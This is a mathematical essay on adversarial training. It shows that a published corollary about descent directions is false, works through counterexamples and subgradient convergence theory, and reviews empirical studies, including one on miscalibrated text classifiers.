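A direction h is a descent direction for φ at θ if φ'(θ, h) is negative, so that a small enough step along h lowers φ. Where φ has a nonzero gradient, the negative gradient is a descent direction, because φ'(θ, −∇φ(θ)) = −‖∇φ(θ)‖². If an example has only one maximiser, then by Danskin's theorem ∇φ(θ) is the loss gradient at that maximiser, so a small enough step against it lowers φ unless it is zero. But several perturbations can tie for the worst, and the attack in the training loop returns only one of them.

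Corollary A.2, in the appendix of the paper by Mądry and colleagues, states that if δ̄ is any maximiser and its gradient v = ∇θg(θ, δ̄) is not zero, then −v is a descent direction for φ. The main text makes the same claim and attributes it to Danskin's theorem. Other papers repeated it, including *TEAM* (2020), which presents an attack based on Taylor expansions and uses almost the same wording. The corollary is false in general, although it holds at almost all weights. The error in its proof is a single change of sign.

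### The error in the proof

The proof applies Danskin's formula in the direction of plus the gradient, h = v. The maximum over all maximisers is at least the value at δ̄, so

φ'(θ, v) = max { v·∇θg(θ, δ) : δ ∈ M(θ) } ≥ v·v = ‖v‖² > 0

This is correct, and it means that φ rises when the weights move along v. The proof then concludes that φ falls along −v, which would follow if φ had a gradient at θ, because reversing the direction would reverse the sign of the derivative. But directional derivatives are one-sided, and they can both be positive in opposite directions, as they are for |θ| at zero.

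The proof needed the derivative along −v, which Danskin's formula also supplies:

φ'(θ, −v) = max { −v·∇θg(θ, δ) : δ ∈ M(θ) } = −min { v·∇θg(θ, δ) : δ ∈ M(θ) }

Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the minimum on the right is at most ‖v‖², so φ'(θ, −v) ≥ −‖v‖². This bound limits how fast φ can fall along −v but doesn't guarantee that φ falls.

The same formula shows that −v is a descent direction exactly when v·∇θg(θ, δ) is positive for every maximiser δ, meaning that v makes an acute angle with the gradient at each one. If the gradient at some maximiser δ′ makes an obtuse angle with v, a small step along −v lowers the loss at δ̄ but raises the loss at δ′. The two losses were equally high before the step, and the robust loss is the maximum over all perturbations, so it rises.

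The corollary's argument does work for a minimum. If ℓ(θ) is the smallest value of g(θ, δ) over S and v is the gradient at a minimiser, Danskin's formula has a minimum in place of the maximum, and

ℓ'(θ, −v) = min { −v·∇θg(θ, δ) : δ a minimiser } ≤ −‖v‖²

Lowering any one of the tied losses lowers the smallest of them. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) validly uses this version of the argument for an attacker who changes both an input and a model's weights to lower a single loss. The argument fails for adversarial training and for Danskin's missile defences because the two sides have opposing goals.

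### A counterexample at a minimum

Cevher shows students at the Swiss university EPFL a one-weight counterexample to Corollary A.2, which the slide labels "proven wrong!". The loss is again g(θ, δ) = θδ, but S is now the whole interval from −1 to 1, so φ(θ) = |θ| and every δ is a maximiser at θ = 0. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1. Because it is nonzero, the corollary implies that φ falls as θ moves in the direction −1. But |θ| has its minimum at zero, and a step of size η in either direction raises it by η.

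The weights in this example were already optimal, so no direction could have reduced φ. The example does show a practical problem, since the gradient at a maximiser need not shrink as training approaches a minimum. It leaves open whether the corollary can fail when φ can still decrease.

### A counterexample with room to improve

It can, and two weights are enough. Let θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and let S contain two perturbations whose losses are

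g(θ, δ₁) = 2θ₁ + θ₂ and g(θ, δ₂) = −θ₁ + θ₂

Their gradients are a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1) at all weights. At θ = (0, 0) both losses are zero, so both perturbations are maximisers and φ = 0. The gradients make an obtuse angle, since a·b = −2 + 1 = −1. The table gives the losses after a step of size η against each of three vectors.

| Step against | New weights | Loss at δ₁ | Loss at δ₂ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
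| a = (2, 1) | (−2η, −η) | −5η | η | η |
| b = (−1, 1) | (η, −η) | η | −2η | η |
| (0, 1) | (0, −η) | −η | −η | −η |

Whichever maximiser the attack returns, a training step with learning rate η raises the robust loss by η, so a smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but doesn't prevent it. A descent direction still exists, because a step against the vector (0, 1), the weighted average of a and b with weights 1/3 and 2/3, lowers both losses.

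Losses are not usually negative, but the example carries over to an ordinary classifier. Take logistic regression without a constant term, one input x = (−0.5, −1) with label y = 1, and an attacker who can change only the first entry, by up to 1.5. The attacker moves that entry to −2 if the first weight is positive and to 1 if it is negative, so the robust loss is

φ(w) = log(1 + exp(w₂ + max(2w₁, −w₁)))

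The expression inside the exponential is the maximum from the previous example. At w = (0, 0) the robust loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the gradients at the two extreme inputs are a/2 and b/2. Moving against either gradient with step size 0.2 raises the robust loss to 0.744, while moving against (0, 0.5) with the same step size lowers it to 0.644.

In the classifier, all the inputs between the two extremes tie as well. When w₁ is zero, the loss doesn't depend on the first entry, so PGD leaves that entry at its random starting value. Whether a small training step lowers the robust loss φ depends on that value. If the start is uniform over the allowed range, the step lowers φ in half of all cases, when the first entry lies between −1 and 0.5, and raises it in nearly all the others.

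### The shortest vector in the hull

The vector (0, 1) comes from a general rule. Let C be the convex hull of the gradients at all the maximisers, and let v* be the shortest vector in C. If v* is not zero, then −v* is a descent direction.

To see why, take any other vector u in C. The whole segment from v* to u lies in C, and no point on it is shorter than v*. Moving from v* towards u therefore cannot reduce the length at first, which means that v*·(u − v*) ≥ 0, or

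v*·u ≥ ‖v*‖² for every u in C

So v* makes an acute angle with the gradient at every maximiser, and Danskin's formula gives φ'(θ, −v*) = −‖v*‖².

When v* is nonzero, no direction is steeper than −v*/‖v*‖. For any h of length 1, φ'(θ, h) is the largest value of h·u over u in C, so it is at least h·v*, which is at least −‖v*‖. The direction −v*/‖v*‖ attains this bound. If v* is zero, the same bound gives φ'(θ, h) ≥ 0 for every h, so no descent direction exists. This happens for |θ| at zero, where C is the interval from −1 to 1.

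In the example with two weights, the averages of a and b are the vectors (3λ − 1, 1) for λ between 0 and 1. The shortest is (0, 1), at λ = 1/3. Its length, 1, is also the fastest rate at which φ can fall from that point per unit of distance.

The corollary holds only in a weaker form, that the gradient at a single maximiser always belongs to C. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states that, for losses that may themselves have kinks, at least one exact maximiser is needed to obtain an element of the subdifferential of φ. For nonconvex functions, this means the Clarke subdifferential, which is the convex hull of all limits of gradients at nearby points. Under Danskin's conditions, it equals C. In the example, both a and b belong to it, yet a step against either one increases φ.

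### A training method that looks for descent

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to Corollary A.2 in which the gradient step raises the robust loss at any learning rate. The corollary had been public for almost six years. Cevher calls the error "subtle" in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a talk on this and related work.

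They also turned the shortest vector into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Instead of one perturbation it uses several:

1. Attack the batch several times to collect different perturbations with high loss.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights at each, holding the perturbation fixed.
3. Find the nonnegative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted average of these gradients as short as possible.
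4. Normalise the resulting vector and step against it.

The third step is a small quadratic problem with one unknown per perturbation, and solving it takes little computation. The attacks take much more. With m separate attacks of K steps each, a batch needs about m(K + 1) forward and backward passes, compared with K + 1 for ordinary adversarial training.

Latorre Gomez, the first author, lists the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training among the contributions of a doctoral thesis. That description fits the ideal method, which uses the gradients at all the maximisers. A real attack may miss some maximisers, and a step against the shortest average of the gradients it did find can then increase the worst-case loss. Suppose the example with a and b had a third maximiser with gradient (3, −0.5). If the attack found only the first two, DDi would step against (0, 1),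 and the loss at the third perturbation would rise by half the step size. If the attack always returned the same perturbation, DDi would take the ordinary step with its length normalised.

Latorre and colleagues first ran DDi and PGD training for 50 iterations on a synthetic problem with two weights, where DDi found better directions. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. To match the theory, they used smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and left out batch normalisation (BatchNorm), a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and spread over the batch. Neither method rose much above 50% robust accuracy in this setting, but DDi improved more steadily, and faster early in training. They claim faster improvement only for the early stages of training such networks.

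Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, also presents runs that put back the parts the theory leaves out: BatchNorm, ReLU, and momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. The advantage did not carry over to the networks people normally use. PGD training still performed better with ReLU and BatchNorm, and the authors acknowledge that current theory cannot explain this. In a lecture for students, Cevher says more bluntly that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

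Even the early advantage is hard to interpret, because DDi's steps differ from those of PGD training in direction, length and the number of attacks used to compute each one. A comparison by epochs ignores the extra attacks, and a comparison with ordinary, unnormalised PGD steps cannot separate the effect of direction from that of length.

### DDi on text classifiers

A later test did separate them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which Cevher also co-authored, applied DDi to language models that classify text. In one task, the model DeBERTa classified film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. Four standard attacks made small edits to the text to try to change the model's answer. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug alters characters.

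DDi at first appeared very successful. Under TextFooler, its accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 17.8% for ordinary training and 19.9% for PGD training. But the DDi model also gave its chosen class an average probability of 99.97% on clean reviews and 99.91% on attacked ones, whereas the ordinary model's average fell from 97.1% to 86.0% under attack. The attacks search by trying edits and observing how the probabilities change, so they have almost nothing to guide them if the probability stays close to 1 whatever the edit.

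Raina and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and traced the overconfidence to the normalisation in step 4. A plausible explanation is that cross-entropy gradients normally shrink as a model becomes more confident, which slows training, while normalised steps keep their length and continue to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. When the researchers added normalisation to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2%.

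They then gave the attacker a simple countermeasure. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a positive number, called the temperature, keeps the ranking of the classes but makes the probabilities less extreme if the temperature is above 1 and more extreme if it is below 1. The attacker chooses the temperature that best fits a set of labelled reviews, searches for adversarial edits on the rescaled model, and submits them to the original one. This removed most of the apparent robustness, as the table shows (accuracy in per cent).

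| Training method | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 33.7 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| PGD, normalised steps | 88.6 | 39.9 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| DDi | 87.9 | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| PGD, normalised steps, rescaled attack | 88.6 | 33.7 | 17.7 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| DDi, rescaled attack | 87.9 | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

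The most informative comparison is between DDi and PGD training with normalised steps, because both use the normalisation but only DDi searches for a descent direction. Normalised PGD scores slightly higher under all four attacks before rescaling and under three of the four afterwards, though several of the gaps are within the variation between runs. The search for a better direction therefore brought no visible benefit on this task. This doesn't prove that the CIFAR-10 result had the same cause, but it is a good reason to check the confidence of models trained with a new method before attributing its gains to better descent directions.

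### Does the corollary hold almost everywhere?

The error might be harmless, because the corollary holds at almost all weights. By Rademacher's theorem, φ has a gradient everywhere except on a set of weights of volume zero, and wherever it has one, the gradient of the loss at every maximiser equals the gradient of φ. The corollary also holds at almost all weights for the average over a finite training set, because a finite union of sets of volume zero has volume zero.

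Mądry and colleagues used a similar argument for another gap in their proof, the kinks that ReLU units put in the loss g itself. They reasoned that training would never reach these kinks in practice because they have measure zero. The argument applies at least as well to ties between maximisers. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, the probability that the first step starts at a point without a gradient is zero.

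Later steps need a little more care because gradient descent can move many starting points to the same place. Let S contain three perturbations with losses θ²/2, θ and −θ. When |θ| > 2, the first loss is the largest and its gradient is θ, so a step of size 1 from any such point lands exactly on zero, where the other two losses tie and φ has a kink. This requires a step size of exactly 1. With a step size of 0.5, a random start with |θ| > 2 hits the kink with probability zero.

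So exact ties should be rare in training, except those built into the network, for example by fixing a weight at zero. But this argument is based on volume, which counts all weight values equally, and training doesn't choose them at random.

### Minimisation leads towards kinks

A tie between two maximisers imposes one equation, g(θ, δ₁) = g(θ, δ₂), on the weights θ, and the solutions usually form a surface with one dimension fewer than weight space. This surface has no volume, but a path through weight space may still have to cross it, just as the equator has no area but a ship sailing from Norway to South Africa has to cross it.

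Minimising a maximum also tends to end on surfaces where maximisers tie. At a minimum of φ, the hull C must contain zero, since otherwise −v* would be a descent direction. So either the gradient at some maximiser is zero, or at least two maximisers tie and their gradients cancel in a weighted average. With cross-entropy, the gradient at a maximiser is often nonzero for all finite model parameters, in which case a minimum requires a tie.

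In logistic regression, adversarial training can drive a weight to a kink in the loss. Suppose that yx₁ = 0.05 for every input, so the first feature always favours the correct label, and that the attacker can change x₁ by up to ε = 0.1. Ordinary training would give this feature a positive weight. Under attack, a positive weight increases the loss because the attacker can reverse the feature's sign. Let p > 0 be the average probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At w₁ = 0, the robust loss rises at the rate (0.1 − 0.05)p if the weight increases and (0.1 + 0.05)p if it decreases. The best value of w₁ is therefore exactly zero, where the term ε|w₁| has its kink, and training pushes the weight towards it from both sides.

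*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) addresses the same kinks in linear classifiers with many features. It writes the weights as a large multiple of a fixed direction plus a remainder r. For each coordinate j where the fixed direction is zero, the margin after the attack contains a term −c|rⱼ|, where c is the size of the perturbation. As the multiple grows, the weights at these coordinates stay close to their kinks, while the other weights move away from theirs.

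Averaging over many examples softens the problem. Let v be the average of the gradients that the attack produces, one per example. For each example, take the greatest distance between its gradient in v and the gradient at any other of its maximisers, and let D be the average of these distances. Danskin's formula, applied to each example in turn, gives

ρ'(θ, −v) ≤ −‖v‖² + D‖v‖

so −v is a descent direction whenever ‖v‖ is greater than D. If one example in a thousand has a tie, D is a thousandth of the gap between that example's gradients, and the step is safe unless the average gradient is almost as small. Early in training, when most examples still pull the weights in a common direction, one maximiser per example should usually be enough. The guarantee has to run out at a minimum. No descent direction exists there, so if v is not zero, D must be at least ‖v‖.

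### Steps of ordinary size

Small enough steps along a descent direction lower φ, but larger ones may not. If a function's gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, then at any weights where the gradient isn't zero, every gradient descent step with a step size below 2/L lowers the function. Near a kink, no single step-size threshold works for all weights.

In the example with gradients a and b, δ₁ is the only maximiser at points just to one side of the tie, where θ₁ > 0. There φ has the gradient (2, 1), and the corollary holds. The loss at δ₁ exceeds the loss at δ₂ by 3θ₁. A step of size η against (2, 1) raises the loss at δ₂ by η, so if η is greater than 3θ₁, that loss exceeds the old maximum and φ increases. The same holds for negative θ₁, by a similar calculation. A step of size η therefore raises the robust loss from every point with |θ₁| < η/3. This band has positive volume,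 and a smaller step size narrows it but does not remove it.

A training step can therefore increase the worst-case loss even without an exact tie, if two perturbations have nearly equal losses and opposed gradients. Near-ties seem to be common, since Cevher reports that attacks from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. This does not show how often their gradients are opposed, which determines how often a training step increases the worst-case loss.

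Individual steps in this example also understate the progress made over several steps. With η = 0.1, start at θ = (0.01, 0), where φ = 0.02. The first step leads to (−0.19, −0.1) and raises φ to 0.09. δ₂ is the maximiser for the next two steps, which both go against b and lead to (−0.09, −0.2) and (0.01, −0.3), where φ is −0.11 and then −0.28. The first weight is back at its starting value, and the robust loss has fallen by 0.3, as much as it would have after three steps with the same η against the shortest vector (0, 1).

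## Why can stochastic gradient descent work without a descent direction?

In the last example, three training steps together lowered the robust loss, although the first one raised it. This happened because the gradient at a maximiser is a subgradient of φ, and stepping against subgradients can make progress without lowering φ at every step.

### The Clarke subdifferential

A nonconvex function may have no plane that touches its graph without rising above it, so the loss of a network needs another definition of a subgradient. Clarke (1975), in *Generalized gradients and applications*, built one from nearby gradients. Let φ be locally Lipschitz, so that it has a gradient at almost all weights. Take every sequence of such weights θₙ that approaches θ and along which the gradients converge. The Clarke subdifferential is

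∂φ(θ) = convex hull of { lim ∇φ(θₙ) : θₙ → θ }

and its elements are the subgradients of φ at θ. Where the gradient of φ is continuous, it is the only subgradient. For |θ| at zero, the limits are −1 and 1, so the subdifferential is the interval from −1 to 1. The function −|θ| has the same subdifferential at zero, although zero is its maximum.

A theorem in the same paper on functions of the form max g(θ, δ) unifies and extends results by Danskin and others. Under Danskin's conditions, ∂φ(θ) is the convex hull of the gradients at all the maximisers, which is the set C from the previous section.

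We can show that ∂φ(θ) lies inside C by considering weights θₙ that approach θ and at which φ has a gradient. That gradient is ∇θg(θₙ, δₙ) for any maximiser δₙ at θₙ. As in the proof of Danskin's theorem, some subsequence of the δₙ converges to a maximiser δ̄ at θ, and by joint continuity the gradients along that subsequence converge to ∇θg(θ, δ̄). Any limit of the gradients of φ is therefore the gradient of g at some maximiser at θ.

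Conversely, suppose that some u in C were not in ∂φ(θ). Then some direction h would make h·u exceed h·v by a fixed margin for every v in ∂φ(θ). By Danskin's formula, φ rises along h at a rate of at least h·u. But its average slope over a short segment is, up to an arbitrarily small error, an average of the slopes h·∇φ at points near θ, and these cannot exceed the largest h·v by a fixed margin. This is a contradiction, so ∂φ(θ) contains every u in C.

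The gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss, so adversarial training with exact attacks is a stochastic subgradient method. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) derives its training algorithms this way for groups of learners that train on their own data and exchange weights with their neighbours.

### Closer to a minimum at a higher loss

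Suppose first that φ is convex and has a minimiser θ*. Let v be any subgradient at θ and take the step θ₊ = θ − ηv. Expanding the square gives

‖θ₊ − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η v·(θ − θ*) + η²‖v‖²

The subgradient inequality, applied at θ*, gives v·(θ − θ*) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ*). Hence

‖θ₊ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η[φ(θ) − φ(θ*)] + η²‖v‖²

The weights move closer to θ* whenever η is less than 2[φ(θ) − φ(θ*)]/‖v‖². Nothing in the argument requires φ to fall.

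The example with a and b had no minimum, but adding a third perturbation with a loss of −1 at all weights gives it one. The minimiser nearest to the origin is (0, −1), at a distance of 1. A step from the origin against a, with step size 0.1, leads to (−0.2, −0.1). This raises φ from 0 to 0.1 but reduces the distance to that minimiser to 0.92. A step against b with the same step size also raises φ to 0.1, and reduces the distance to 0.91. For a step against a, the formula limits the step size to 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, and a step size of exactly 0.4 leaves the distance at 1.

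If no subgradient is longer than G and training starts at a distance D from θ*, adding up the inequality over T steps gives

lowest φ reached − φ(θ*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

More steps shrink the first term but not the second, so training with a constant step size can stall. For example, gradient descent on |θ| with η = 0.1, started at 0.05, jumps between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. The loss stays at 0.05, which equals ηG²/2, and the gradient never shrinks. With η = D/(G√T), the bound becomes DG/√T, so reaching a loss within τ of the minimum takes at most (DG/τ)² steps.

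The bound is weak if G is large, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* constructs a case where it is useless. For any number of steps T above 64/ε, it trains logistic regression on a single example with one entry of 2 and 16T⁴ tiny entries whose signs the attacker can flip. The best weight for each tiny entry is zero, but during training all these weights jump back and forth across zero. The subgradients can have lengths of order T², so DG/√T grows with T. Whatever the step size, the robust loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on ε. If training continues indefinitely, the loss rises infinitely often, even between weights where φ is differentiable. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step.

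This construction is extreme, since with T = 100 the example has 1.6 billion entries. The paper proves that on any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the robust loss goes to zero at a rate of about 1/t after t steps, for every constant step size. Because this loss has no minimiser, the proof applies the distance inequality to a series of comparison points instead of a fixed θ*.

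### Weak convexity

The loss of a network is not convex in its weights, but a weaker property is enough. Suppose g is ℓ-smooth in θ for every δ, meaning that its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved, with the same ℓ for all perturbations. Then

g(θ′, δ) ≥ g(θ, δ) + ∇θg(θ, δ)·(θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

This is the same as saying that g(θ, δ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ. The added term doesn't contain δ, so it can move in and out of the maximum:

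φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² = max { g(θ, δ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² : δ ∈ S }

The right side is a maximum of convex functions and therefore convex. So φ is weakly convex, and so is its average ρ. If v is the gradient at a maximiser δ, then φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ) together with the first inequality gives

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

which is the subgradient inequality with a quadratic error. Weak convexity allows kinks like that of |θ| but rules out kinks like that of −|θ|.

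A deep network multiplies weights from different layers together, so usually no single ℓ works for all weights. If the units are smooth, some ℓ works on any bounded region.

A robust loss can be weakly convex without being convex. For example, let S = {−1, 1} and g(θ, δ) = δ(θ² − 1). Then φ(θ) = |θ² − 1| and ℓ = 2. The minima of φ are at θ = −1 and θ = 1, where φ is zero and has kinks, and φ has a local maximum of 1 at θ = 0.

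### The Moreau envelope

For a nonconvex function it is harder to say what progress means. The distance to a minimiser no longer has to shrink. The gradient is a poor guide too, since at θ = 1.001 the gradient of |θ² − 1| is 2.002 although the minimum is only 0.001 away. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, measure progress with a smoothed copy of the function, the Moreau envelope:

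φ_λ(θ) = min over θ′ of { φ(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2λ) }

Write θ̂ for the θ′ that attains the minimum. If λ is less than 1/ℓ, there is only one, and φ_λ has a gradient everywhere, equal to (θ − θ̂)/λ. The point θ̂ has three useful properties. Its distance from θ is λ‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖, its loss is no higher than that of θ, and φ has a subgradient there of length at most ‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖. So if the gradient of the envelope is no longer than a tolerance τ, then θ lies within λτ of a point that is stationary up to τ. Such a θ is called near-stationary. (A point is stationary if zero is a subgradient there, which under Danskin's conditions means that no descent direction exists.)

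For φ(θ) = |θ² − 1| and λ = 1/4, the point θ̂ is 1 for every θ between 0.5 and 1.5. At θ = 1.001, the gradient of the envelope is only 0.004 because θ is close to the minimum.

The envelope also shows progress in the original example with a and b, even though φ increases. A step of size 0.1 from the origin against either a or b raises φ by 0.1. With λ = 1, the envelope falls from −0.5 to −0.58 if the step is against a, and to −0.595 if it is against b.

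The general proof repeats the distance argument with θ̂ in place of the minimiser. Set λ = 1/(2ℓ) and take a step θ₊ = θ − ηv. Since θ̂ is one of the candidates in the minimum that defines φ_λ(θ₊),

φ_λ(θ₊) ≤ φ(θ̂) + ℓ‖θ̂ − θ₊‖² = φ_λ(θ) + 2ℓη v·(θ̂ − θ) + ℓη²‖v‖²

By the subgradient inequality with a quadratic error, v·(θ̂ − θ) is at most φ(θ̂) − φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖². The definition of θ̂ and weak convexity imply that φ(θ) exceeds φ(θ̂) by at least (3ℓ/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖², so v·(θ̂ − θ) is at most −ℓ‖θ̂ − θ‖². Substituting ‖θ̂ − θ‖ = ‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖/(2ℓ) gives

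φ_λ(θ₊) ≤ φ_λ(θ) − (η/2)‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖² + ℓη²‖v‖²

With a small enough step size, every step lowers the envelope unless the envelope's gradient is already small. If v is random, the same inequality holds on average as long as the average of v is a subgradient.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy add up over T steps, choose the best constant step size, and find that about 16ℓΔG²/τ⁴ steps are enough for an expected envelope gradient of at most τ. Here Δ is the initial height of the envelope above the minimum of the loss, and G² bounds the average squared length of v. (Papers usually write the rate as ε⁻⁴, where ε is the tolerance, not the perturbation size.) The known guarantee for SGD on smooth nonconvex functions has the same order, so kinks of this kind do not worsen the order. The theorem also covers training that projects the weights back into a bounded convex region after each step, which helps with networks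 that have no global ℓ.

The training algorithm never computes the envelope, which appears only in the proof. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) instead uses the envelope as the training loss and runs gradient descent on it. This is meant to make training stable, so that replacing one training example changes the result only a little.

### Near-stationary points can be poor

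The gradient of the envelope is zero at θ = 0, the local maximum of |θ² − 1| between its two minima. Gradient descent moves away from this stationary point after the slightest disturbance, but it can get stuck at other bad stationary points.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure in ReLU networks. If every unit in a layer outputs zero on all the training inputs, no gradient passes back through that layer, and the layers after it can learn only a constant answer. The attacker can't change a constant answer, so adversarial training favours inactive units. Liu and colleagues observed this failure mainly in narrow networks trained with large ε. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that small networks trained against PGD could end up always predicting the same class, even though the same networks learned to classify accurately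 with ordinary training.

The guarantee is also weak because it applies to weights picked at random from the whole training run, not to the final ones, and it assumes that every attack finds an exact maximiser. Reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of steps in the bound by 10,000, and for a real network ℓ and G are unknown and probably large.

### Why a random example is enough

The theory requires the average of v to be a subgradient of ρ. Here v is the gradient vᵢ at a maximiser for example i, which is drawn at random from the n training examples. If every example's robust loss is differentiable at θ, the average of the vᵢ is ∇ρ(θ), so the sampled gradient is unbiased.

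When the data follow a continuous distribution, ρ is an integral, and moving the gradient inside the expectation requires an extra condition. Suppose that near θ, each example's robust loss changes by at most K times the distance the parameters move, where K may depend on the example but has a finite average. If almost every example's robust loss also has a gradient at θ, then by the dominated convergence theorem, ∇ρ(θ) is the average of those gradients.

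Averaging over continuous data can remove kinks. Let S contain −1 and 1, and let the loss on an example x be δ(θ − x). Its robust loss is then |θ − x|, which has a kink at θ = x. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the average robust loss for θ in that range is (1 + θ²)/2, which is smooth. With n training examples instead, ρ has n kinks, and its slope jumps by 2/n at each. Averaging cannot remove a kink that every example has at the same point. In logistic regression, the term ε|wⱼ| has a kink at wⱼ = 0 for every example, so ρ does too.

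At a shared kink, ρ has no gradient to estimate, but the average of the sampled vectors vᵢ is still a subgradient. Each vᵢ satisfies the subgradient inequality with a quadratic error, and averaging these inequalities over the examples gives the same inequality for ρ, with the average of the vᵢ as its slope. The proof for the envelope uses only this property of v. Davis and Drusvyatskiy assume this about the sampling, but in adversarial training with exact attacks it follows from the structure of the maximum.

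For other functions with kinks, the average of subgradients may not be a subgradient of the average function. For example, |θ| and −|θ| both have 1 as a Clarke subgradient at zero. Their average is the zero function, whose only subgradient is 0, but the average of the two subgradients is 1. This can't happen to ρ under the smoothness assumption, because weak convexity rules out kinks like the one in −|θ|.

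### Does the loss fall in practice?

Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on PGD-perturbed training images fell steadily during training on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They took this as evidence that the gradients are usable even though real networks violate Danskin's conditions. But a fall over a long run doesn't show that each step lowers the loss, so the result fits the subgradient account at least as well as the false corollary.

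On CIFAR-10, the training loss dropped sharply with each reduction in the step size η. We would expect this from the convex bound, because its second term is proportional to η. But noise from random batches also makes training stall at a level that depends on η, even when the loss is smooth, so the drops are not evidence about kinks in particular.

Liu and colleagues studied the kinks more directly. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most K per unit of change in the input. Two perturbations in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart, so when the maximiser jumps from one to another, the gradient of the robust loss can jump by up to 2εK, even if the weights barely change.

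To look for such jumps, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD and shifted the weights by equal small amounts in opposite directions. They then attacked the same images at both sets of weights. The two attacks produced very similar perturbations when the shifts were along a random direction, but much less similar ones when the shifts were along the direction in which the loss curves most. The robust error also rose sharply along that direction. This is consistent with the worst perturbation changing abruptly, although a smooth but rapid change would look the same at shifts of this size.

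The same group measured the length of the batch gradient over the last 2,000 updates. It was almost zero without attacks and grew with ε. They concluded that adversarial training keeps moving instead of settling at a critical point. They also proved an upper bound on how often large gradients occur, but the bound does not approach zero with more steps. An upper bound cannot show that the gradients stay large. Large gradients would not show that training has failed either, because gradients need not shrink near a minimum at a kink. The measurement also includes sampling noise, which remains high when a network still makes errors on many perturbed training images.

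Their remedy was to start with ε = 0 and gradually raise it to its full value. This reduced the error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a strong 100-step attack from 57.3% to 55.7%. The possible jumps should be larger for attacks that may change a few pixels by any amount, because two such perturbations can be far apart. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found a more rugged loss for these attacks than for those limited by the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

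### Larger and noisier gradients

In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022) compared the gradients of individual examples in ordinary and adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on photographs of house numbers, and cut the step size to a tenth at epoch 75. The gradients had a larger average norm and a larger variance in adversarial training throughout. After the cut, both quantities fell in ordinary training but rose in adversarial training, the variance drastically.

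Noisier gradients slow SGD down, so an optimiser called ENGM shortens any example's gradient whose norm exceeds a limit α before averaging over the batch. This prevents a few examples from dominating the step. Computing each example's gradient separately increased the time per update from 0.60 to 5.06 seconds. However, the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights was found to be roughly proportional to the norm of the gradient with respect to the input, which is quick to compute for a whole batch. Approximations based on this took 0.75 to 0.83 seconds. ENGM and its variants improved robust accuracy on all three image datasets tested.

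They also prove a convergence bound that depends on α instead of the variance. However, shortening the gradients makes them biased. If two examples have gradients 10 and −1 and the limit is 1, ENGM averages 1 and −1 to get 0 and leaves the parameters unchanged, although the true average is 4.5 and ρ can still fall. ENGM may improve robustness partly because it gives less weight to the examples with the largest gradients, and so minimises something other than ρ.

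### Measurements from 2026

The step-size limit for smooth functions, 2/L, can also be read as a limit of 2/η on the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Above that limit, a step may raise the loss. Ordinary training of networks with full-batch gradient descent typically raises the sharpness to about 2/η and keeps it there. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* measured the sharpness during adversarial training of four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and found that it rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend. With random perturbations in place of the attack, the sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so changing the inputs at every step does not explain the difference.

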